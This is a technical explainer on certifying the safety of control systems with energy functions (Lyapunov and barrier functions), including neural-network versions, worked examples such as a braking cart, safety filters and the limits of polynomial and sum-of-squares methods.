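# Verifying neural-network energy functions for safety certification of control systems

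## What an energy function proves about a controlled system

An energy function assigns a number to every possible state of a machine. If the number changes according to certain rules, this proves that the machine settles where its designers intended, or that it stays out of danger. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in the 1890s to study stability, and control engineers have used it ever since, mostly with functions simple enough to write down and check by hand. For robots, aircraft and vehicles with complicated dynamics, nobody may know a suitable formula, so researchers have begun to train neural networks to represent the function. The proof requires certain inequalities to hold at every point of a continuous region, but training covers only finitely many points. Verification means proving the inequalities for the trained network or finding a state at which they fail.

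### State, input and closed loop

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that fixes how it will move from now on, once the inputs are known. For a pendulum the list holds an angle and an angular velocity. The input u is whatever the controller can set at each moment, such as a motor torque or a braking force, and because real actuators have limits, u must come from an allowed set U. The dynamics tie the two together:

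ẋ = f(x, u)

The dot means "rate of change over time". Computers act at separate time steps, so many authors use discrete time, x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where f gives the next state rather than the state's rate of change.

A controller is a rule u = π(x) that picks an input for each state. Substituting this rule into the dynamics gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), a system with no free input. If f and π are reasonably smooth, each starting state has exactly one future. We usually can't write a formula for that future, even for a pendulum with friction. Energy functions are useful because proofs that use them don't need one.

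### From friction to Lyapunov's conditions

The idea of an energy function comes from physical systems such as a pendulum with friction. The pendulum's mechanical energy is E = ½ml²θ̇² − mgl cos θ, for mass m, length l, angle θ and gravity g. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion gives Ė = −kθ̇², where k > 0 measures the friction. The energy never rises, and it falls whenever the pendulum moves. The loss stops for an instant at the top of each swing, but gravity sets the pendulum moving again unless it is already at an equilibrium, so the pendulum must eventually come to rest. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) uses this example to motivate Lyapunov's generalization, which applies the same argument to any function that behaves like dissipating energy, whether or not it measures physical energy.

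Put the target state at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V on a region around it satisfies

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 at every state other than 0.

The gradient ∇V gives the rate of change of V per unit of movement in each direction, and f is the velocity, so their dot product is the rate at which V changes along the motion. Computing it requires only the present state. For discrete time, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the decrease condition as V(g(x)) < V(x), where g maps each state to the next one under the controller.

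These conditions force nearby states to converge to the target. Let c be a number for which the sublevel set V ≤ c is bounded and lies inside the region where the conditions hold. A motion that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. Along the motion, V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the state would stay forever in the bounded band where V lies between L and c. There V̇, being continuous and negative, would stay below −m for some fixed m > 0, so V would fall by at least m every second and eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. So L = 0, and since V is zero only at the target, the state converges to the target. The stronger condition V̇ ≤ −αV, with α > 0, also guarantees that V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

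The pendulum's own energy does not quite meet the strict condition, because Ė = 0 at every turning point. The argument above therefore needed an extra remark about gravity, which LaSalle's theorem makes precise.

A set is forward invariant if no trajectory of the closed loop that starts in it ever leaves. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target, and a sublevel set of V gives a provable part of it. Tedrake's example is the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = ½x². Here V̇ = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, so every state between −1 and 1 converges to zero. The estimate is exact, since the system stays at ±1 if it starts there and diverges if it starts beyond them.

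Proving that V decreases on a region does not make every state in it safe to start from, because a trajectory can leave the region while V is still falling. In discrete time, it can jump past the boundary in one step. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles this by taking a larger region that contains every one-step successor of the verified region. Let c\* be the smallest value of V in the larger region outside the verified one, and choose any c < c\*. From a verified state with V < c, the next state has a lower value of V, so it must also lie in the verified region. The set of verified states with V < c is therefore forward invariant and belongs to the region of attraction.

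### Barrier functions and the safety index

Safety is a weaker demand than convergence. A car need not come to rest at a chosen point; it only has to stay out of a collision. A Lyapunov function could prove this, but it makes every one of its sublevel sets invariant, when one set would be enough. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call that overly restrictive and use a function h that protects a single set, the states with h(x) ≥ 0, all of which must be acceptable. The condition is that at every state of the set some allowed input u gives

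ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x), with α > 0.

The general theory allows any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero in place of αh. Because the input has not been fixed, h is a control barrier function and the set is control invariant, which means a controller can keep the state in the set by choosing suitable inputs. A safety filter is a program that chooses these inputs while the machine runs.

If the controller always picks an input that satisfies the inequality, h decays no faster than exponentially at rate α, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) and a positive h stays positive. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the inequality becomes ḣ ≥ 0. Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the edge, the set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on the edge.

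Earlier versions of the method required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, objected that this prevents the state from approaching the edge, even from far inside. Replacing the 0 with −αh lets h fall quickly far from the edge and reduces the allowed rate of decrease to zero at the edge.

Some papers use the opposite sign convention. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) treats potential functions, barrier functions and safety indices as variants of one object, an energy function φ for which lower means safer and φ ≤ 0 means safe. Setting φ = −h turns the barrier condition into φ̇ ≤ −αφ. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but readers have to check the sign in each paper, especially since the function's name does not determine it. *Safe Control Under Input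 Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022), for example, uses the φ ≤ 0 convention but calls the function a barrier function.

The safety index also has a discrete-time form. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows an input only if the next value of φ is at most max{φ(x) − η, 0}, for a fixed step η > 0. If the current state is safe (φ ≤ 0), the next state is also safe. If it is unsafe, each step either lowers φ by at least η or brings it to zero or below.

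### The braking cart

A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the closing speed v, between 0 and 8 m/s. The only input is the braking u, between 0 and 4 m/s², and the dynamics are

ḋ = −v, v̇ = −u.

The obvious choice h = d fails. At the wall ḣ = −v, which is negative for any moving cart whatever the brake does. The function has to include the distance that the cart needs in order to stop. A cart that brakes at a constant rate b stops within v²/(2b), which suggests

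h = d − v²/(2b), with b > 0 still to be chosen.

If h ≥ 0 then d ≥ 0, so the protected set contains no collisions. For the barrier condition, differentiate:

ḣ = ḋ − (v/b)v̇ = −v + uv/b = v(u/b − 1).

ḣ is largest at full braking, u = 4, where it equals v(4/b − 1). If b ≤ 4, that value is never negative, while −αh is never positive inside the set, so the inequality holds at every state of the set and the function is valid. If b > 4, any moving cart on the edge h = 0 has ḣ < 0 under every allowed input, so the inequality fails there and the function is not valid.

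| b (m/s²) | Distance at which h = 0, at 8 m/s | Best achievable ḣ there | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 m | +8 m/s | yes, but cautious |
| 4 | 8 m | 0 | yes, the largest valid set |
| 5 | 6.4 m | −1.6 m/s | no |

In the last row, a cart that brakes fully from 6.4 m still hits the wall at about 3.6 m/s. The function's shape is fine, but it assumes a stronger brake than the cart has. Input limits usually determine whether a barrier function is valid.

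The cart example also shows the effect of α. With b = 4 and α = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≥ 4(1 − h/v). At 8 m/s, it requires no braking until the wall is 16 m away, then 2 m/s² at 12 m and the full 4 m/s² at 8 m. The older rule ḣ ≥ 0 would require full braking at any distance, even 100 m. Ames, Xu and colleagues work out a realistic related problem, adaptive cruise control, in which a car with limited braking follows another whose speed varies.

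This is a solution in parametric form. The designer fixes a family of functions with a free parameter, and algebra reduces a claim about infinitely many states to a condition on that parameter. This worked because v factored out of ḣ, leaving a bracket that contains no state variables.

### When the function is a neural network

In a feedforward network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A ReLU unit applies max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A tanh unit applies a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. Li and colleagues give a minimal ReLU example, max(0, 2x − 1) + 3, which equals 3 up to x = ½ and then rises with slope 2. Larger ReLU networks are also affine on finitely many pieces, with kinks where the pieces meet. The gradient does not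 exist at a kink, so conditions written with ∇h need restating there, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out.

A neural energy function, often called a neural certificate, is a V or an h computed by such a network, alone or inside a larger formula. The network's weights, which may number in the thousands, take the place of b. The network is only a candidate until someone has verified it.

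Some conditions can be built into the formula. Liu, Liu and Dolan start from a function ρ that is at most zero at acceptable states, and replace it with ρ\* = (nn(x) − nn(xₑ))² + ρ(x), where nn is a tanh network and xₑ is a state that the designer knows to be safe. A square is never negative, so ρ\* ≥ ρ, and training can shrink the acceptable region but never enlarge it. No such construction guarantees that the limited inputs suffice. On a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs, the trained function met that condition at 99% of boundary states, compared with 79% for a hand-designed function, and more than 99% of the simulated runs stayed safe. At the worst state found, φ still rose at a rate of about 15 under the best allowed input. The result is useful engineering but does not prove invariance, and Liu, Liu and Dolan say they gave up formal guarantees to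 handle a system of this size.

### Why passing samples prove nothing

A verifier is a program that tries to prove an inequality at every point of a region. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it eventually proves every true claim and refutes every false one. It refutes a claim by finding a counterexample, a state at which the candidate breaks a condition, such as d = 6.4 m and v = 8 m/s for the cart with b = 5. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Returning "unknown" uses computing time but does not make the verifier unsound.

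Testing can find a counterexample, but no number of passed tests proves that a function is valid. For the cart with b = 4.00001 and α = 1, the function is invalid, but the inequality fails only in a strip at most 0.02 mm wide along the edge of the set. If d runs up to 20 m, the strip fills about one part in two million of the state space, and a million random samples have a 60% chance of missing it. This fault is harmless because the cart would touch the wall at about a centimetre per second. But three ReLU units can form a ridge as narrow and steep as their weights allow, so the width of a fault in a network is no guide to its severity.

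Gaps between sampled points grow with the number of dimensions. A regular grid of a million points has a thousand values per axis for the cart, but only four for the quadcopter with its pendulum. The system also doesn't visit states at random. A controller that lets h decrease before it intervenes brings the machine to the edge of the set, where barrier functions fail.

A minimised training loss likewise leaves room for counterexamples outside the training data, so *SEEV* (2024), a method for training and checking ReLU barrier functions, includes an exact verifier. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the usual procedure, in which a learner fits the network to finitely many samples, and a sound verifier then checks it over the whole domain and returns any counterexample for further training. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural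 Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) still offers simulation of randomly chosen trajectories as a weaker alternative to formal verification, because the formal check can be hard to scale.

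## How energy functions are used to build safe controllers

Engineers use energy functions in four ways: to prove that a finished controller is safe, to correct the commands of an untrusted controller, to train a controller together with its safety proof, and to keep a reinforcement learning agent from taking dangerous actions. Each use requires proving a different inequality, and the damage if that inequality fails also differs.

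### Proving a finished controller safe

Once the rule π is fixed, the function only has to describe the closed loop ẋ = f(x, π(x)). *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) gives three conditions for a function B, which has the opposite sign to h. B must be at most zero at every state where the system may start, positive at every forbidden state, and decreasing (Ḃ < 0) wherever B = 0. To reach a forbidden state, the system would have to cross B = 0 from below, which the last condition rules out. The verifier checks the input that the controller chooses instead of searching for a safe one, and the function is not used to run the machine after the proof.

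Suppose the braking cart coasts until the wall is 10 m away and then brakes fully. With h = d − v²/8, every state on the edge h = 0 has d ≤ 8 m, so the controller applies u = 4 there, which gives ḣ = 0 and makes the set invariant. If the cart starts braking only at 7 m, the edge state d = 8, v = 8 has u = 0 and ḣ = −8, and the cart goes on to hit the wall at 2.8 m/s. However, a counterexample doesn't always mean the controller is dangerous, because it rules out only the function being tested. A different function might still prove the controller safe.

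### Filtering the commands of an untrusted controller

A proof about a fixed controller lapses as soon as someone retrains it, and for a human driver there is no π to analyse. A safety filter leaves the controller alone and corrects its output. At each moment it takes the requested input u_req and solves

minimise ‖u − u_req‖² over all u in U, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

The solution is the allowed input nearest to the requested one. Many machines have control-affine dynamics, meaning ẋ is the sum of a term that doesn't depend on the input u and a term proportional to u. This makes ḣ linear in u. If the input limits are also linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) credits the idea to a 2014 paper by Ames and colleagues.

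With b = 4 and α = 1, the cart at 6 m from the wall and closing at 6 m/s has h = 6 − 36/8 = 1.5 and ḣ = 6(u/4 − 1) = 1.5u − 6. The condition 1.5u − 6 ≥ −1.5 gives u ≥ 3. The filter raises a braking request of 1 m/s² to 3 m/s² and leaves a request of 3.5 m/s² unchanged. If the driver never brakes, the filter holds ḣ at exactly −h, so h falls as 1.5e^(−t) and the cart approaches the wall without ever reaching it.

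With the invalid b = 5, h is 2.4 at the same state and the condition again gives u ≥ 3, so testing that state doesn't distinguish the two functions. At 7 m and 8 m/s, h = 0.6, so the state is inside the supposedly safe set, but the condition requires u ≥ 4.625, which no allowed input satisfies. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, and even full braking ends in a collision at 2.8 m/s.

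For a filter, the verifier must therefore check the barrier condition with u restricted to U. With unlimited braking, every positive b would pass.

In practice, engineers usually add a slack variable, a penalised amount by which the input may miss the condition, so that the program always returns a command instead of failing. Liu and colleagues did this for their quadcopter with a pendulum and warned that the safety guarantee no longer holds whenever no allowed input is strong enough to meet the condition. Their simulations support the warning. With the hand-designed function, about a fifth of the runs left the set, which is roughly the share of edge states at which no allowed input was strong enough.

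### Learning the controller and the function together

A designer who has neither a controller nor an energy function can train both at once. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this on a car that moves at constant speed and steers to follow a straight line. It starts within 1 unit of the line and must stay within 5 units, with a heading error of at most 90 degrees. The controller network has five hidden units and the barrier network has ten. Training uses sampled states, including a grid of 65,536, and adds a penalty for each state that breaks one of the three conditions. It continues until the total penalty is zero. An SMT solver, which can prove a formula for all real values of its variables, then checks the conditions between the samples.

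Training the controller and the barrier network together can help when no small network can prove a given controller safe, because a slight change to the controller may make the proof easy. But joint training also makes the final check more important. Both networks fit the same samples, so the controller may act unsafely between those samples, exactly where the barrier network is wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found that their controllers usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability.

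A controller can violate its input limits if training enforces them only through a penalty, because the optimiser can accept violations in exchange for better performance. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) compares its filter, which treats the limits as hard bounds, with SABLAS, a 2022 method that trains controller and barrier jointly. On SABLAS's own benchmark, the filter stayed within the actuator limits in every episode, while the jointly trained controller did so in 53%. The trade-off was that the filter reached the goal in 71% of episodes, compared with 89% for SABLAS.

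### Constraining reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller, called the policy, learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Collisions may be too rare in the trials to teach it much. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a hand-written barrier function in two ways during training. A filter corrects each unsafe action before the simulated robot carries it out, and the reward drops whenever the filter intervenes. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random two-dimensional navigation tasks, some with the filter still running and some without it.

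| Safety measures during training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| None | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy that trained only behind a filter did worse without it than a policy with no safety training, presumably because it had come to rely on the filter's corrections. The combined method also worked on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which walked around obstacles and climbed steps 0.3 m high with no filter running. A policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on the same steps.

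The required proof depends on whether the engineer keeps the filter after training. If the filter stays, its condition must have a solution at every state in the set. Yang and colleagues use a formula that places no limit on the filter's correction, and for obstacle avoidance they model the robot as a point that can change to any velocity instantly, so a proof about that model would not carry over to the robot's joints and motors. If the engineer removes the filter, the policy controls the system alone and needs a proof of its own closed loop. The best unfiltered policy failed 7% of tasks, so training with a valid barrier function does not provide that proof.

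### Safety-index synthesis

Users normally supply only a constraint φ₀ ≤ 0, such as "stay at least a metre away". This constraint usually fails as an energy function for the same reason that h = d failed for the cart: the input does not appear in φ̇₀, so no command can change the trend at once. Safety-index synthesis adds derivatives of φ₀ until the input has an effect:

φ = φ₀ + k₁φ̇₀ + … + kₙφ₀⁽ⁿ⁾, with every kᵢ ≥ 0.

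*Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) defines the task as finding coefficients for which, at every state with φ ≥ 0, some allowed input gives φ̇ < −η, for a fixed η. The goal is persistent feasibility, meaning that a safe input exists now and at every later step. A filter lacks this property if it finds a safe input at one step but steers the machine to a state that has none.

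For the cart, φ₀ = −d and φ̇₀ = v, so φ = −d + kv and φ̇ = v − ku. Under full braking, φ̇ = v − 4k, so k must be at least 2 to keep φ from rising at the top speed of 8 m/s, and slightly more if φ has to fall by a fixed η. With k = 1, φ rises at 4 m/s at top speed even under full braking. With k = 2, the index works, but the cart must keep 16 m away at 8 m/s, twice its stopping distance, because φ is linear in speed and the stopping distance is quadratic. Removing this extra distance requires a different formula, such as −d + v²/8, not just different coefficients.

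*Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2022) replaced sampling with an algebraic method. It expressed the claim that a safe input exists at every point on the boundary as a polynomial problem that a solver can settle, and applied the method to robot arms and ground vehicles. *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023) extended the synthesis to input limits that vary with the state.

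### MIND-SIS and its successors

This kind of algebra needs equations of motion. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wei and Liu, 2021) considers a vehicle whose dynamics f are a ReLU network fitted to data. Its method, MIND-SIS, tunes a safety index in advance and then solves an optimisation problem at every time step.

For collision avoidance, the index is φ = d_min^α₁ − d^α₁ − α₂ḋ + β, where d is the distance to the obstacle, ḋ is its rate of change and d_min is the required distance. An evolutionary algorithm chooses α₁, α₂ and β. It draws candidate values from a normal distribution, scores each candidate by the share of sampled states that have no safe input, and shifts the distribution towards the best candidates. While the vehicle drives, the controller looks for the input that brings the next state closest to a reference path without breaking the safety condition. Because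 f is a ReLU network, Wei and Liu formulated this search as a mixed-integer program instead of a quadratic program. Each ReLU unit whose state is uncertain gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. A solver can find the true optimum, but in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of units. For their three networks, solving took between 0.36 and 1.24 seconds per step on average.

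The optimality gap that Wei and Liu report, below 10⁻⁸, is the average tracking error in tests without a safety constraint. Trying 100,000 random inputs at each step left an error of 0.012. In separate tests with the safety condition, the tuned index had no violations and always had a safe input available in 100 random collision-avoidance tasks and 100 vehicle-following tasks. A hand-tuned index also avoided violations, but it reached states with no safe input in 11% and 18% of the tasks, respectively. All of these tests were run on the learned model, so they don't show whether the controller would be safe on a vehicle that moves differently from its model.

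The synthesis does come with a theorem, but its conditions are demanding. Suppose that every relevant state lies within δ of a sample, and that each sample has an input that satisfies the condition with a margin of

ε = k_φ(1 + k_f dt)δ,

where k_φ and k_f bound how fast φ and f vary and dt is the time step. If the vehicle applies the sample's input at a neighbouring state, its next state differs from the sample's by at most (1 + k_f dt)δ, so φ differs by at most ε and the margin absorbs the difference. The proof overlooks one detail. Outside the safe set, the target for the next step depends on the current φ, which also differs between the sample and its neighbour. The corresponding proof by Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, allows for this with a further k_φδ.

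The guarantee therefore requires the margin and the sampling density as well as the absence of infeasible samples. For their experiments, Wei and Liu report only that they found no infeasible samples. They used 40,000 samples for collision avoidance, or about 14 values per axis in four dimensions, and they acknowledge that the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

To speed up the online step, Hu and colleagues replaced the 0/1 variables with polynomial upper bounds on the ReLU units, and report that control became 10 to 100 times faster. The bounds give only a range for the next state, so the index must leave a safe input even for the worst state in that range, which shrinks the protected set. Their method still tunes the index on samples. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) instead computes an invariant set for the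 learned model and builds it into a predictive controller, on the grounds that choosing a formula for the index in advance restricts the sets it can describe.

### Why designers turn to networks

The main argument for neural energy functions is that they don't require anyone to work out the right formula by hand, which would be hard for a system with ten coupled variables. For example, the formula that Liu and colleagues designed by hand for the quadcopter limits angular velocity only when the motion is away from upright. It therefore classifies a pendulum swinging fast towards upright as safe, although the pendulum may overshoot and topple.

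Tight input limits make the guess harder still, because the set must exclude every state from which the available thrust cannot recover. Liu and colleagues trained their network by repeatedly searching the boundary for states where the available inputs could not keep the system inside the set, and correcting the function there. They also added a training term that rewarded larger sets, because a filter leaves the machine more freedom when it protects a larger set. On a simpler system, a pole balanced on a cart, the learned set reached 95% of the largest possible volume. On the quadcopter, a predictive controller kept the machine safe about as often as the network did, but from a set only 8% as large. The hand-designed set was much larger than either, but partly because it included states from which the quadcopter could not recover.

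More recently, Vamsi and colleagues simulated a racing car with six state variables, sliding tyres and a motor delay. At speed, a car that has not yet touched an obstacle may already be unable to avoid it. They therefore labelled a training state as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated for 1.5 seconds, kept the car clear of obstacles. Among states outside obstacles, this changed the labels of 0.34% of those below 1 m/s and 4.37% of those above 4 m/s. They trained networks on these labels and used the networks in a filter.

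On 200 new track layouts at 4 m/s, the planner alone crashed or left the track 12 times. Adding the learned filter prevented all of these failures and barely changed the success rate (84.5% against 84.0%). A filter with a hand-written barrier function, designed for a simpler model of the car, had 70 unsafe runs, far more than the planner had with no filter.

The evidence for the learned barrier is still statistical. Vamsi and colleagues chose a safety margin at which the networks classified no unsafe state in a held-out sample as safe. Their filter may relax the barrier condition when it conflicts with the actuator limits. Zero failures in 200 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

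## Why a network is harder to analyse than a quadratic or a polynomial

For the braking cart, one line of algebra reduced the safety proof to checking that b ≤ 4. Quadratic and polynomial energy functions keep some of this simplicity on larger systems, because standard calculations can both find and verify them. Neural networks can represent functions that quadratics and polynomials cannot, but their structure makes them harder to verify.

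### Quadratic functions

A linear system has the form ẋ = Ax, where A is a fixed matrix. For a function V = xᵀPx, with P a symmetric matrix, the rate of change is another quadratic:

V̇ = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

A quadratic of this kind is positive at every nonzero state if and only if all the eigenvalues of its matrix are positive. V is therefore a Lyapunov function if P has only positive eigenvalues and AᵀP + PA has only negative ones.

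*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) describes the standard procedure for finding P, which is to solve the linear equations AᵀP + PA = −I and then test whether P is positive definite. If the equations have no solution, or P is not positive definite, the system is not asymptotically stable. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of states.

A unit mass on a spring with friction obeys ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂. The procedure gives V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², for which V̇ = −x₁² − x₂². The mechanical energy, ½(x₁² + x₂²), changes at the rate −x₂², which is zero at every turning point, as it was for the pendulum. The extra term x₁x₂ makes V̇ negative at those points too.

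For a nonlinear system, engineers apply the same procedure to the linearisation, the linear system that best matches f near the target. If the linearisation is stable, the resulting quadratic is a valid energy function for the nonlinear system in some neighbourhood of the target. To find how far that neighbourhood extends, engineers must check the quadratic against the full dynamics.

### Sum-of-squares programming

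When f and V are polynomials, the Lyapunov conditions become two polynomial inequalities, V > 0 and −V̇ > 0. Deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is already intractable in the worst case. Sum-of-squares programming therefore asks for something stronger that is easier to check, namely that the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. For example,

x⁴ + 2x²y + 2y² = (x² + y)² + y²,

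so the left-hand side can never be negative. To find such a decomposition of a polynomial p, one lists all products of the variables up to half the degree of p in a vector z, and looks for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that p = zᵀQz. Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of Q. A problem that combines linear equations with an eigenvalue condition is a semidefinite program, and efficient solvers for these exist. The coefficients of V also enter linearly, so a single program can find V and prove it.

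The cost lies in the size of Q, which has one row for each product in z. For ten states:

| Degree of V | Rows in the matrix for V | Rows in the matrix for −V̇, if f is cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 66 |
| 4 | 66 | 286 |
| 6 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 8 | 1,001 | 3,003 |

A symmetric matrix with 1,001 rows has about half a million separate entries, and the solver has to choose all of them.

The method can also miss valid functions. Motzkin's polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, yet it is not a sum of squares. Ahmadi's doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), uses a version of this example. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but no sum-of-squares proof at that degree. They also prove that if all terms of f have the same degree and some polynomial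 Lyapunov function exists, then one with a sum-of-squares proof exists too, though it may have a higher degree and so need a larger matrix.

### Stable systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function

Some stable systems are out of reach at every degree. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published a small example in 2011:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

*On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves that every trajectory converges to the origin, using V = log(1 + x₁²) + x₂². If s = x₁²/(1 + x₁²), so that 0 ≤ s < 1, then V̇ = −2(x₂² − s·x₂ + s). The bracket is positive everywhere except at the origin, because s² < 4s whenever s is positive.

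The trajectories can travel very far before they converge. x₂ decays, but x₁ grows as long as x₂ is above 1. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = k, the exact solution gives x₁ = e^(k−1)/k when x₂ reaches 1. That is about 810 for k = 10 and about 9 million for k = 20.

A Lyapunov function must be lower at the end of this detour than at its start. If V is a polynomial, its value at the start grows only as a power of k, but its value at the end grows exponentially in k, because a function that proves convergence from everywhere must increase without limit as x₁ does. For large enough k, V would therefore rise along the trajectory, so no polynomial works. The 2018 paper proves that no ratio of polynomials works either. The logarithm works because it turns the exponential growth of x₁ into roughly 2k, which is less than the k² that V loses as x₂ decays.

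*A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) points out that this system has a stable linearisation, so a quadratic Lyapunov function works near the origin. The same paper constructs a two-variable system of degree seven that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, even locally.

Ahmadi had conjectured that a stable system always has a polynomial Lyapunov function when all terms of f have the same degree. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system in two variables and checked the main result in the proof assistant Lean 4. In polar coordinates the system is ṙ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ̇ = r². The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and further inwards in others, so that each full turn shrinks r by a factor of about 535. Their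 Lyapunov function needs to vary greatly with direction to fall steadily along this path, and its values at the same distance from the origin differ by a factor of up to about 22,000. They prove that no positive polynomial of any degree can vary with direction in the way the system requires, although a ratio of polynomials can.

These theorems concern the whole plane or the immediate neighbourhood of the origin, whereas certification usually concerns a bounded region. For the 2011 system with |x₁| ≤ 10, the quadratic V = x₁² + 26x₂² decreases at every state except the origin. Its rate of change is

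V̇ = −2x₁²(1 − x₂) − 52x₂²,

which could only be positive for x₂ > 1. There x₁²(x₂ − 1) is at most 100 · x₂²/4 = 25x₂², so the second term wins.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a system for training and checking ReLU Lyapunov functions, uses a network for this example because no polynomial proves global stability. One of its test regions is the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 10, where the quadratic meets the same conditions as the network. Checked only on that square, neither function can show that every starting state in it converges, because the trajectory from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10 leaves the square and reaches x₁ = 810. The quadratic's largest sublevel set inside the square extends only to x₂ = 1.96. Widening the region does not help, because the quadratic's coefficient of 26 must grow with the square of the width. This keeps the sublevel set below x₂ = 2, so extending it further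 requires a function with a different shape.

### How far quadratics can go

A verifier that checks the exact condition can prove a surprising amount with a quadratic. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, studied the case where the controller has not yet been chosen, so the condition is that some input makes V decrease. They took P from an optimal-control problem for the linearised system and checked the condition with Z3, an SMT solver that can decide any polynomial inequality.

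Z3 took about 20 milliseconds to prove that the condition held at every state for a two-state oscillator and for a four-state chain of masses and springs, and less than a second for a 12-state chain. For an inverted pendulum, an earlier project had trained a network with 1,545 parameters that was valid only locally. When polynomial bounds replaced the sine, a quadratic passed globally in 10 milliseconds.

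The last example, a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, has no global quadratic energy function. The verified quadratic still covered more of the state space than a sixth-degree sum-of-squares function. A tanh network with two layers of 30 units, verified by another solver, covered a much larger region than either.

All of these tests allow unlimited control input, and the team leaves input limits to future work. The results therefore provide little evidence about machines whose actuators are the main constraint. They still suggest trying a quadratic first and training a network only if the region the quadratic certifies is too small.

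### What makes a network harder

A quadratic is one formula over the whole state space, while a ReLU network is a different affine function on each of its activation regions, and there can be many regions. In two dimensions, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line. A new line that crosses k existing lines adds at most k + 1 regions, so a single layer of 20 units gives at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. In n dimensions, the maximum for 20 units is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(20, 0) through C(20, n), which is 60,460 when n = 6.

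Deeper layers cut these regions further. However, the maximum and the number of units are often poor guides to how many regions a real network has. Yarbrough and colleagues counted the regions of two networks with eight inputs, each within its own test domain. The network with two layers of 64 units had 734 regions, while the one with two layers of 256 had 6.4 million.

The condition to verify contains the product ∇V · f. If both factors are polynomials, one can multiply them out and cancel terms. For ẋ = −x and V = x², this gives V̇ = −2x², which is never positive. Suppose instead that a verifier uses only the range of each factor for x between −1 and 1. The gradient 2x lies between −2 and 2, and the velocity −x lies between −1 and 1, so the verifier can show only that V̇ lies between −2 and 2. The ranges leave out the fact that the two factors have opposite signs whenever x ≠ 0.

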